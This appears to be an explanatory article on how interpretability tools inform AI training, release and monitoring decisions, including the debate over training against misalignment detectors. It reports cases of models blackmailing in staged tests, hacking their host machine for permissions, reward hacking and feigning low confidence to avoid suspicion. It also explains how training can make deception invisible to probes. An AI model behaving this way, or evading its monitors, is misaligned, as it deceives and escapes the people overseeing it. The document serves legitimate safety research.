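# How interpretability research informs training, oversight and retraining decisions for AI systems

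## Reading a model's internals, and the decisions this can inform

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model as it turns input text into output text. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Inspecting a model means using its internal numbers, and not only its outputs, to judge what it is doing. A developer who does this may learn something that is not apparent from the model's answers, and may then change the training data, hold back a release or monitor the model more closely in use. Researchers in the field disagree about how good the evidence is and which of these decisions it can support.

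### Activations, and why the code does not contain the reasons

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers to make new lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The multipliers are the model's parameters, or weights, which are fixed once training ends. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, so it changes with the prompt. In a large model, this list has thousands of entries.

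Programmers write the code that runs a model, but the same code can run an honest model or a deceitful one, depending on the weights. Programmers don't write the weights. A training program gives the model a piece of text, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers need to design only this training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. When a model refuses a request or deletes a file, it isn't following a rule that someone wrote in the code. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compared training to evolution in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Both processes keep what works, whether or not a human can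 understand it.

Every number in the model is visible, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. Early researchers hoped that each neuron, a single unit of the network, would stand for one concept, but most neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many of them. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simplified example: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Such a pattern is called a direction, because a list of numbers can also represent an arrow in space, and most interpretability tools look for directions. Some researchers still study single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons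 in open-weight models generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Probes, and the difference between readable and used information

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as deception, from a model's activations. They collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run the model on both, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight from a vector w, sums the results and adds a constant b, the bias, to give the score w·h + b. If the score exceeds a threshold, often zero, the probe classifies the property as present.

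Imagine a model whose activations are only three numbers long, and a probe for whether a user's request is harmful. Fitting has produced the weights w = (0.9, −0.4, 0.2) and the bias b = −0.5. A request for help with a cyberattack gives the activation h = (1.2, 0.5, 0.8), so the score is

0.9 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.08 − 0.20 + 0.16 − 0.50 = 0.54.

This is above zero, so the probe flags the request. A request for a cake recipe gives h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.5) and a score of 0.27 − 0.36 + 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.49, so it passes. If the researchers fitted the probe by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, a score of 0.54 corresponds to an estimated probability of about 63% that the request is harmful. A developer who wants to miss fewer harmful requests could lower the threshold to −0.5, but the probe would then also flag the cake request.

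The positive score means that harmfulness can be read from the activation, but it does not prove that the model uses this information. If every later layer multiplied the first of the three numbers by zero, changing that number from 1.2 to 0 would take the score from 0.54 to −0.54 and stop the probe from firing, but the model's reply would stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues note that real probes can also be trained on activations with no causal connection to the output. They conclude that a probe should only suggest hypotheses, which other experiments must test.

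Nanda told 80,000 Hours about his team's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The team found that jailbroken models still represented the request as harmful while they helped with it, but the jailbreak had disrupted that information's effect on refusal. A probe on an earlier layer could therefore still catch the request. For monitoring, it may be enough that the information is readable, whereas researchers explaining why the model complied have to establish which information it used. Nanda also warned against being too impressed by the very high detection rate in this experiment, since attackers have had little opportunity to try to defeat such probes.

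Probes take little compute because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway, which makes them practical for checking traffic as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what was intended) and describes probes that detect it in real time. But a probe can find only what somebody thought to label. It may also respond to a topic or tone that often accompanies the property in the training examples, rather than to the property itself, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want probes tested on data unlike their training data.

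### Steering, sparse autoencoders and descriptions in words

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and observing the effect on the model's behavior. This gives causal evidence, which a probe score cannot. In steering, they add or subtract a direction v, so that the activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the intervention. Astral Codex Ten recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, in a staged scenario, was about to be made useless and found emails showing that the employee responsible was having an affair. The researchers had identified directions that correspond to emotions. Strengthening "desperation" made Claude more likely to blackmail the employee, and strengthening "calm" made it more likely to accept its fate.

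A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses the other weakness of probes, their dependence on concepts chosen in advance. It is a small second network with two halves. The first converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the activation from that list. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few non-zero entries, which researchers hope will make each entry, or feature, represent a single concept. People or other models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

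Results have only partly supported this hope. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a list of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features left out a good deal of the information in the activations. The features found also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

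Even a well-named feature can mislead researchers about its role in a model's behavior. Anthropic studied episodes in which its Claude Mythos Preview model took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to gain more permissions, and found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active. According to Astral Codex Ten, suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, because they had been part of trains of thought that led away from the risky act. The names were apparently accurate, but it was wrong to infer from them that the features were driving the aggressive actions.

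The newest of the main tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), puts activations into words. It is a pair of models: one describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. Developers train the two together so that the rebuilt activation matches the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet about a carrot. The description mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only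 about half the time.

These descriptions are easy to believe because they are easy to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that they sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the text the model is processing, and that errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. The company's researchers look for recurring themes and try to corroborate them by other methods. The tool also requires too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes.

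### Why outputs and written reasoning may not suffice

Reading what a model writes takes far less work than reading its internals. Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, and reading this text is enough to find many faults. However, a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes cases where the model states this recognition from cases where it is visible only in the model's internals. In both cases, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

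Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for evaluation awareness that Claude doesn't state. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model actually believed, but they vary as one would expect if they track something real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that measured awareness fell when they rewrote test inputs to be more realistic.

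More recent figures are higher, though they come from a different measure. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a system card is the report a company publishes on a model's capabilities and safety tests at release) counts transcripts from automated behavioural audits that contain internal signs of test awareness an AI judge could connect to a concrete choice by the model. The figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

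A steering experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on detecting that it was being tested. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's staged scenario, but did so 7% of the time when researchers suppressed every internal sign they could find that it treated the scenario as fake. The true rate may not be 7%, because the suppression may have been incomplete or may have disturbed other things as well.

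Written reasoning can also be incomplete, because a model can work things out without writing them down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey adds that Anthropic is increasingly interested in inspecting models' internals partly because written reasoning will likely become a weaker safeguard. In one case, Mythos Preview came across an answer key by accident and then gave the correct answer with low confidence. A reader would take this for honest doubt, but a tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model was avoiding too much confidence because it would "look suspicious".

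### The stages of a model's life and the decisions at each

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text and acquires most of its knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies to users. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout these stages, then release the model for use.

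Inspecting a model while it is learning from examples can inform a decision to change the data. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the cause was not clear from the replies. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

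Reinforcement learning raises harder choices, because a model that cheats successfully earns a higher score. A developer who sees signs of cheating in the activations might stop the run, restart it from an earlier checkpoint with a better scoring rule, or choose between two checkpoints that perform equally well. Anthropic has watched for such signs with an automated pipeline, described in *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card. The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from this stage of training and used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. Here the features give people a reason to look more closely. A developer could also penalize the model during training when such a feature activates, which is much more contentious.

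Release decisions start inside the company, whose own staff often use a model first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before internal deployment, and lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers can also release a model with restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's stated reason is the risk of misuse rather than anything found in the model's activations, but a worrying finding there could lead to the same kind of restriction.

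Once a model is in use, its developer has to decide how closely to monitor it and whether to withdraw it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes are the lowest layer, followed by AI reviewers and investigators, and then human responders. After an incident, a company also needs to know how worried to be. Nanda's team examined a model that had seemed to act to preserve itself and concluded that it was just confused. A finding like that is a reason not to withdraw a model, whereas evidence of a settled aim would be a reason to withdraw it.

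Finally, a developer may use what inspection found in the current model to choose different data, tasks or scoring rules for the next one. Nanda thinks that confidence in one generation might justify more confidence in the next, but acknowledges that it might not.

Researchers hold four main views of what inspection is for. One is that developers should use it to test models but never to train them, since penalising a detected concept may just teach the model to represent it in a way the detector misses. Others think that internal signals should help to train models, because they can reveal faults that don't show in the outputs. A third, more modest view is that inspection is one partial source of evidence and should be used on the problems where it has an advantage over other methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a similar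 position for Google DeepMind's team. The most sceptical view is that inspection cannot by itself produce a safe successor, because even knowing accurately what is wrong with one model does not tell its developer how to train a more capable one without the fault.

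## The view that inspection should test models but not train them

If a probe for deception fires on a model during training, the developer could penalise the model each time until the probe stops firing. Some researchers think this would be a serious mistake and want developers to use the probe only to check whether training has worked.

### Why a penalty can hide a fault

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, argues that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Its reasoning is that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

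Suppose the three-number probe from the earlier worked example detects deception instead of harmful requests, and it fires on a deceptive model whose activation is again (1.2, 0.5, 0.8), with a score of 0.54. Training could remove the penalty by making the model honest, which might lower the first number. But it could also raise the second number, which has a weight of −0.4, from 0.5 to 2.0. The score would then be 1.08 − 0.80 + 0.16 − 0.50 = −0.06, and the probe would not fire. If the later layers don't use the second number, the model's replies would be as deceptive as before. Either change would remove the penalty, so the result depends on which one training reaches more easily.

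Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned the argument into a rule. He says developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method by which the model produces it or on the technique for analysing that method, because they rely on that technique to detect misbehaviour. Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought led models to hide their intent. That result concerns written reasoning and a fixed monitor. Mowshowitz extends the rule to every interpretability technique, and he expects essentially the same outcome if the developer keeps updating the monitor.

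The AI researcher Steven Byrnes considers the argument "100% right" for language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes a kind of system to which it might not apply. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way. The brain's reward system responds to the belief that a friend is suffering, and the reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the belief, so the part that supplies the signal is separate from the part that the signal trains. Language models have no such division, so a penalty based on their activations can alter those same activations. Byrnes later added that even the divided system could go wrong, because if it happened to deceive someone without its reward system detecting the deception, the reward would make it more likely to do so again.

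Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position similar to Mowshowitz's, though less absolute. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models. A doctor might scan a patient to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and scan again to see whether it is working. Similarly, a developer would inspect a model, change its training by other means, and inspect it again. The findings do influence training, since they are the reason for the change, but the developer avoids rewarding the model for a clean scan.

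Amodei compares inspection to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers hold back to check whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its training examples. He would be "very hesitant" to train production models directly on features or other interpretability outputs, because those outputs would then lose their value as an independent check.

### Discarding a model or training it until it passes

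Matt MacDermott (2025) points out in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that when a detector flags a model, a developer who won't train against the detector can discard the model and train another by a different method. He was answering the claim that the only choices are to pause AI development or to train against the detector.

The advantage of doing this is easiest to see with numbers. Call a model misaligned if it has aims its developers did not intend, and sound if it doesn't. Suppose that half of all training runs produce misaligned models, and that a detector flags 80% of these and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 runs, it flags 40 of the 50 misaligned models and 5 of the 50 sound ones. If the developer discards everything it flags, 55 models remain, of which 10 are misaligned:

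0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%.

Now suppose the developer keeps all 100 models and trains the flagged ones until they pass. Suppose also that this training fixes half of the 40 misaligned models the detector caught and leaves the 5 wrongly flagged models sound. The other 20 are still misaligned but no longer trigger the detector. With the 10 that the detector missed at the start, 30 of the 100 models are misaligned. Training has therefore reduced the share of misaligned models from 50% to 30%, while discarding the flagged models would have reduced it to 18%. The detector is also no longer useful, since every model now passes.

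Training could do better than this if it fixed more of the models. If f is the share of caught models that training truly fixes, the share still misaligned is 0.10 + 0.40 × (1 − f), which is below 18% only when f is above about 80%. The developer would need good reason to believe that f is that high, and the detector could not provide it, because it gives the same result for fixed and unfixed models.

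In MacDermott's example, only 10% of training runs produce sound models, and the test passes 90% of sound models and 10% of misaligned ones. Retrying until a model passes gives a 50% chance that it is sound. If the developer instead trains with a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. He assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes, so training can reach the second with a small change to the weights. The 50% follows from the assumed rates, but he acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about where training would lead.

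He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the test and the prize, and the first passer-by gets the translation from ChatGPT. The test is the same, but Bob has given people a reason to pass it and time to find a way to do so without knowing French.

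### When training on the detector could still win

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, shows that the calculation doesn't settle the matter in general. It uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If A means that a model is sound and T that it passes the test, then

odds of A given T = [P(T given A) / P(T given not A)] × odds of A.

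In the example with 100 runs, the odds that a model is sound start at 1 to 1. A sound model passes 90% of the time and a misaligned one 20% of the time, so passing multiplies the odds by 4.5, which gives an 82% chance that the model is sound. Training on the detector reduces this multiplier to 1, but it also improves the starting odds, to 70 to 30 in the example. Whether this training is worth doing depends on which effect is larger.

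The balance could favour training on detectors at an early stage. A weak model may be unable to fake a test that a stronger one could fake easily, and its values may not have settled. The reply compares this to signs of cultural values that are reliable in children but not in adults. Training at that point might give the model better values, which it would keep as it became more capable. This is speculative, but it shows that probability theory alone cannot justify a blanket rule against training on detectors. The rule also depends on the factual premise that such training mostly hides faults, which may hold for some detectors and stages of training but not for others.

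Discarding has assumptions of its own. The figure of 18% treats runs as independent, so that a failure says nothing about the next attempt. In practice, one company's runs share much of their data, code and methods, as well as the people who thought of them. Take the extreme case, in which the company's approach produces either only sound models or only misaligned ones, with even odds. If the first model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is still 18%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is

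(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 64%.

A company that always retries until something passes would end up with a misaligned model half the time, just as if it had never run the test. The failures are still evidence that the company should change its approach, and a company that simply tries again is ignoring that evidence.

The company must also be able to afford failed runs. In the example with independent runs, it needs 1.8 runs on average for each model that passes. In the reply to MacDermott, each run hypothetically costs $10 billion, and at that price a company might give up after discarding a few. If it can pay for only one run, it may have to release a model that failed, so improving the odds on the first attempt matters most. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is cheaper than starting again, but the new run may inherit whatever caused the fault.

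Discarding models that fail also doesn't help much when the detector is poor and sound models are rare. In MacDermott's example, 1% of models are sound and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound. He adds that several decent detectors could do much better if they are independent of one another.

### How retries use up the test

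Repeating the test weakens it, because developers learn from failures and change the training recipe in ways they hope will pass. If each new run were a random draw, they could repeat the test any number of times without this problem. Amodei therefore warns against using inspection too many times within one production run to guide changes in training. Each use reveals a little information about the test, though training on the test directly reveals it much faster, because a pass or fail gives at most one bit per model, whereas a detector built into training can score every example.

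Suppose a developer is choosing between two training recipes, and half the models from each are misaligned. With recipe A, the detector catches 80% of the misaligned models, as before. Recipe B produces a subtler fault, and the detector catches only 40% of the misaligned models. Overall, 55% of models from A and 75% of models from B pass, so a developer who goes by the pass rate will choose B. But 40% of the models that pass under B are misaligned, compared with 18% under A. Choosing by pass rate has therefore favoured the fault that the detector is worse at finding, even though nobody trained on the detector.

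Mowshowitz considers this indirect pressure harder to avoid than the direct kind. He quotes OpenAI's researchers, who worried that repairing only the loopholes their monitor found might push a model towards cheating that the monitor would miss, though they had not seen this happen. MacDermott is fairly relaxed about the risk, because machine-learning researchers constantly reuse their validation data (the data on which they compare versions of a model) and find this a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data. That experience is encouraging, but it comes mostly from tasks where researchers can collect new examples with known answers, and no one has a fresh supply of frontier models known to be misaligned.

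Developers can also train against a check by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood, a non-profit AI safety organisation, estimates that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught the 8% error by checking 100 random samples. Activations are less likely than written reasoning to leak in this way, because a reward function normally takes text as input and a developer would have to build extra machinery to give it anything else.

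It isn't clear how much harm such accidents do. OpenAI also graded chains of thought by mistake, and its researchers found that their measure of how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during that training. When they retrained one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, the score was again unaffected. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, though the measure could have missed a smaller one.

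### Why some check has to stay outside training

The most common objection to the rule is that it singles out internal signals for no good reason. Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), points out that all training optimises some proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, a model trained to give answers that people rate highly may learn to give answers that only look good. Developers accept this risk when they train on behaviour, and Nanda sees no principled reason to forbid it when they train on activations.

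*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces a comment in which Bronson Schoen replies that the point is to have a detector that training has not touched. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. If the developer also trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the worry is that the model may now represent it in some other way, and the developer has no untouched detector left to check. Schoen also expects companies to use any method that helps them until somebody proves that it causes obfuscation, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

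Nanda replied that inspection includes many tools, and that training against one may leave others intact. If so, a developer could train on some detectors and reserve the rest, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes. But it is hard to know whether the reserved detectors have different blind spots. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose training left 30 misaligned models out of 100, now applies a second detector and discards the models it flags. If it catches 80% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of the 70 sound ones, 6 of the remaining 69 models are misaligned, or about 9%, compared with 18% when discarding with the first detector alone. But if training has also made the misaligned models undetectable to the second detector, all 30 pass along with 63 sound ones, and 32% of the remaining models are misaligned. More models would pass in that case, which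 the developer could easily take as a sign that the training had worked.

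## The view that internal signals should help train models

People who want to train models on internal signals mostly accept that penalizing a fault that a detector finds can hide the fault. They argue that training on outputs alone also has a serious weakness, and that this risk depends on how the developer uses the detector in training.

### What training on outputs leaves open

A developer who trains on outputs decides what a good answer looks like and rewards the model for producing it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, objects that this gives no guarantee about the process behind the answer. Scoring well in training would be useful to a capable model whatever its aims were, so good scores don't show that the aims are good.

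In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda says that some questions may be easier to settle from a model's internals, such as whether the model did something for the right reasons, or whether it behaved well only because it knew it was being trained or watched.

Suppose a model makes two attempts at a coding task. One solves the problem, and the other just hard-codes the outputs that the tests check for. Both pass, so both get a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average, so it favors neither attempt. Now suppose training subtracts half the score of a reward-hacking probe from each reward, and that score is 0.1 for the real solution and 0.9 for the hack. The rewards become 0.95 and 0.55, with an average of 0.75, so training makes the real solution more likely and the hack less likely.

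A careful reviewer could also catch this hack by reading the code, but reviewing every attempt is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking a claim properly required a second model with web search. They fitted probes to the results of such checks, then used the probes to supply the reward at about a ninetieth of the cost of checking with the second model.

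Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a broader plan for training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, complains that developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again, with no means of steering along the way. He also says that each training example teaches several things at once. A model trained on arithmetic solved in pirate-speak gets better at arithmetic and also talks more like a pirate.

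To separate these lessons, McGrath starts with the gradient, the direction of change that would reduce the training error fastest. He measures how closely each sparse autoencoder feature's direction lines up with the gradient, and weights the result by how active the feature is. This gives a labelled list of what training on the example would change. A developer, or a language model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate-speak. But a change that none of the autoencoder's features captures would go through unnoticed.

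### A probe in the loss or in the reward

The most direct method adds the probe's score to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = task loss + λ(w·h + b),

where λ sets how much the score counts. Training then sends gradients through the probe. For a linear probe, the gradient of the added term with respect to the activation h is λw, so the probe's own weights tell training how to lower its score. In the earlier example, where the score was 0.54, subtracting 0.6w from the activation lowers it to about −0.07. The probe no longer fires, though nothing in the calculation required the model to behave better.

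Training against a probe pushes a model most strongly towards evading detection, and most supporters of the view reject the method. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* explains that reward hacking probably depends on circuits throughout the model, whereas the probe reads a single direction, which training can easily rotate. McGrath, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), called the method an "extremely bad idea".

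A developer can instead wait until the model has finished an attempt and subtract the probe's score from the reward. The usual reinforcement learning methods then change the weights in the direction

A × ∇ log P(attempt),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote, ∇ denotes the gradient, and A is how far the reward was above or below what was expected. The probe affects only A, a single number, so the gradient carries no instructions for moving the activations away from the probe.

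Training still creates indirect pressure, because it reinforces any attempt that the probe misses. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can go wrong. The model's activations may shift so that the probe no longer works, or the model may learn to write deceptive text that never triggered the probe in the first place. They found that obfuscation emerged in a realistic coding environment.

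Supporters reply that an accurate probe makes this unlikely. If 50 of 100 attempts are honest and 50 are hacks, and the probe catches 48 of the hacks, then 50 of the 52 attempts it doesn't flag are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. This is right about the first round, but it can fail later if hacks earn more reward. Suppose that honest attempts pass the tests half the time, hacks always pass, and the penalty cancels the reward for each hack the probe catches. If each round multiplies the weight of each kind of attempt by its average reward, then after five rounds the honest attempts have fallen from 50 to about 1.6, while the undetected hacks are still at 2. The result would be better if the model also learned to solve the problems honestly, because honest attempts would then earn more reward.

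One commenter on Nanda's post disagreed that the reward is the safer place for a probe. The commenter guessed that a model trained with a probe in its reward would learn to avoid probes in general, whereas training with gradients through one probe would probably break only that probe. Nanda replied that researchers should find out whether this is true.

As a further protection, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training, called the student, writes text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes read the copy's activations. Because the probes don't read the student's own activations, the student can raise its score only by changing what it writes. When a monitoring probe flags a claim, the student maintains, retracts or corrects it, and separate probes grade retractions and corrections. The reward multiplies this grade by scores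 for legibility and staying on topic, so gibberish gets a low reward even if a probe grades it highly. When run with the monitoring probes, the trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original.

However, the frozen copy can't detect why a student wrote its text, and detecting this was part of the appeal of internal signals. If two students write the same text, one because it is honest and the other because it suspects a test, the copy computes the same activations for both and gives them the same reward. The method is therefore better suited to training for factual accuracy than to training for motives. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that he wouldn't currently recommend these techniques for making a model less deceptive.

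### Steering or removing a direction during training

Developers can also change the activations while the model learns, without scoring them at all. To remove a direction u, scaled to length one, they replace h with

h − (h·u)u.

If direction u represents an unwanted trait, the model can't use that representation to fit the training examples, so it may learn to fit them in another way. The developers stop removing u once training ends. This method doesn't train the model to lower a score for the trait, but if the examples exhibit the trait, the model may still learn it through other representations. Goodfire describes this failure in a related method, which removes the direction from the gradient instead of the activations. McGrath says that a model trained this way on pirate-speak learns it through other components, such as later layers.

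Preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during training, which may, counterintuitively, reduce the pressure on the model to learn the trait. Suppose the training examples show a pirate style of strength 1.0 and the model starts at 0.1. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the missing 0.9. If steering supplies it instead, training changes the weights very little, and the strength falls back to 0.1 when the developers stop steering. A real trait isn't a single number, so steering is unlikely to replace the weight changes this completely.

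Balsam compares this to inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in its training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable, so that a successful hack doesn't also teach it to ignore instructions.

### When the wanted lesson is easier than evasion

Nanda's main argument for optimism is that training tends to teach a model whatever is easiest to learn. If the model can do well on a task only by defeating the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the model could also do well by learning what the developer wants, Nanda thinks the intervention only has to make the unwanted lesson harder to learn than the wanted one.

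This might help with emergent misalignment. Researchers have found that training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The examples fit both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to be malicious in general. Suppose the broad lesson takes 2 units of change to the model and the narrow one takes 3, so the model normally learns the broad one. If developers block the broad lesson with an intervention that takes d units to defeat, learning it takes 2 + d units, and the model will learn the narrow lesson instead whenever d is above 1. If the task rewarded general malice, the narrow lesson would not be an alternative, and even a large d might not keep the model from learning the broad one.

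Hallucinations may be a favourable case for training on internal signals, because a model can often correct a false claim from memory or admit that it doesn't know. Balsam suggested that a competing incentive could change this, and McGrath gave the example of human raters who like confident answers and can't always check them. Nobody can yet measure in advance how hard it will be for a model to learn the intended behaviour or to evade the signal, and a more capable model might find both easier.

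Nanda also thinks that using a model's internals to train it to write tidier code or adapt to a user's culture is much less likely to damage safety audits than using them to train it to be safe. He doubts that critics have as much to lose as they believe, because he doesn't yet trust any lie detector for models.

### Whether to refit the probe

Any of these methods can go out of date as the model changes, so a developer might refit the probe, perhaps every 100 training steps. If the model's information about deception moved from the first number in the activation to the second, the new probe would give the second number more weight. Nanda expects refitting to make the training more effective but also more dangerous. Researchers could probably fit a new working probe after training against a frozen one, but training against refitted probes penalises every representation that such a probe can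 find.

Suppose two numbers in the activation are both 1 or both −1 when the model is deceptive, and have opposite signs when it is honest. No linear probe can separate the two cases, because each number is equally likely to be positive or negative in either case. A later layer could still combine the numbers and use the information.

A commenter on Nanda's post replied that training against a refitted probe has the same odds as training against the first one. Suppose that training against a probe has a 50% chance of making the model honest, a 40% chance of moving the information to where a new probe can find it, and a 10% chance of hiding it from new probes as well. A developer who trains 100 models against one frozen probe and discards those that a new probe catches keeps 60, of which 10, or 17%, are secretly dishonest. A developer who instead refits the probe and continues training whenever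 the information has moved eventually keeps all 100, which is 40 more models with the same share secretly dishonest.

That result depends on the odds staying the same. Nanda replied that continued refitting puts much more pressure on the model to become impossible to probe. If the chances after the first refit were 30% honest, 40% moved and 30% hidden, the final share of secretly dishonest models would be 30%. The same commenter instead proposed recomputing the probe at every step, with gradients flowing through the fitting itself. Moving the information would then bring no benefit in training, since the probe would follow it. Encodings like the one with matching signs could still evade the probe, though the commenter was sceptical that they would always arise.

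### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes would instead build a system that separates beliefs from desires, which he compares to human compassion. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he simplifies desires to a learned formula that scores thoughts or plans from the belief system. Prediction errors train the beliefs and reward trains the desires, so a penalty based on a probe of the beliefs directly changes only the desires.

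Suppose three numbers describe each plan: the deception the probe recognises, the expected gain, and the deception the probe doesn't recognise. Plan A is (1, 1, 0) and plan B is (0, 1, 1). If the model's desires initially give these numbers the weights (0, 1, 0), both plans score 1. Penalties for detected deception might change the weights to (−2, 1, 0), which lowers plan A's score to −1. Plan A's description hasn't changed, so the probe still recognises its deception.

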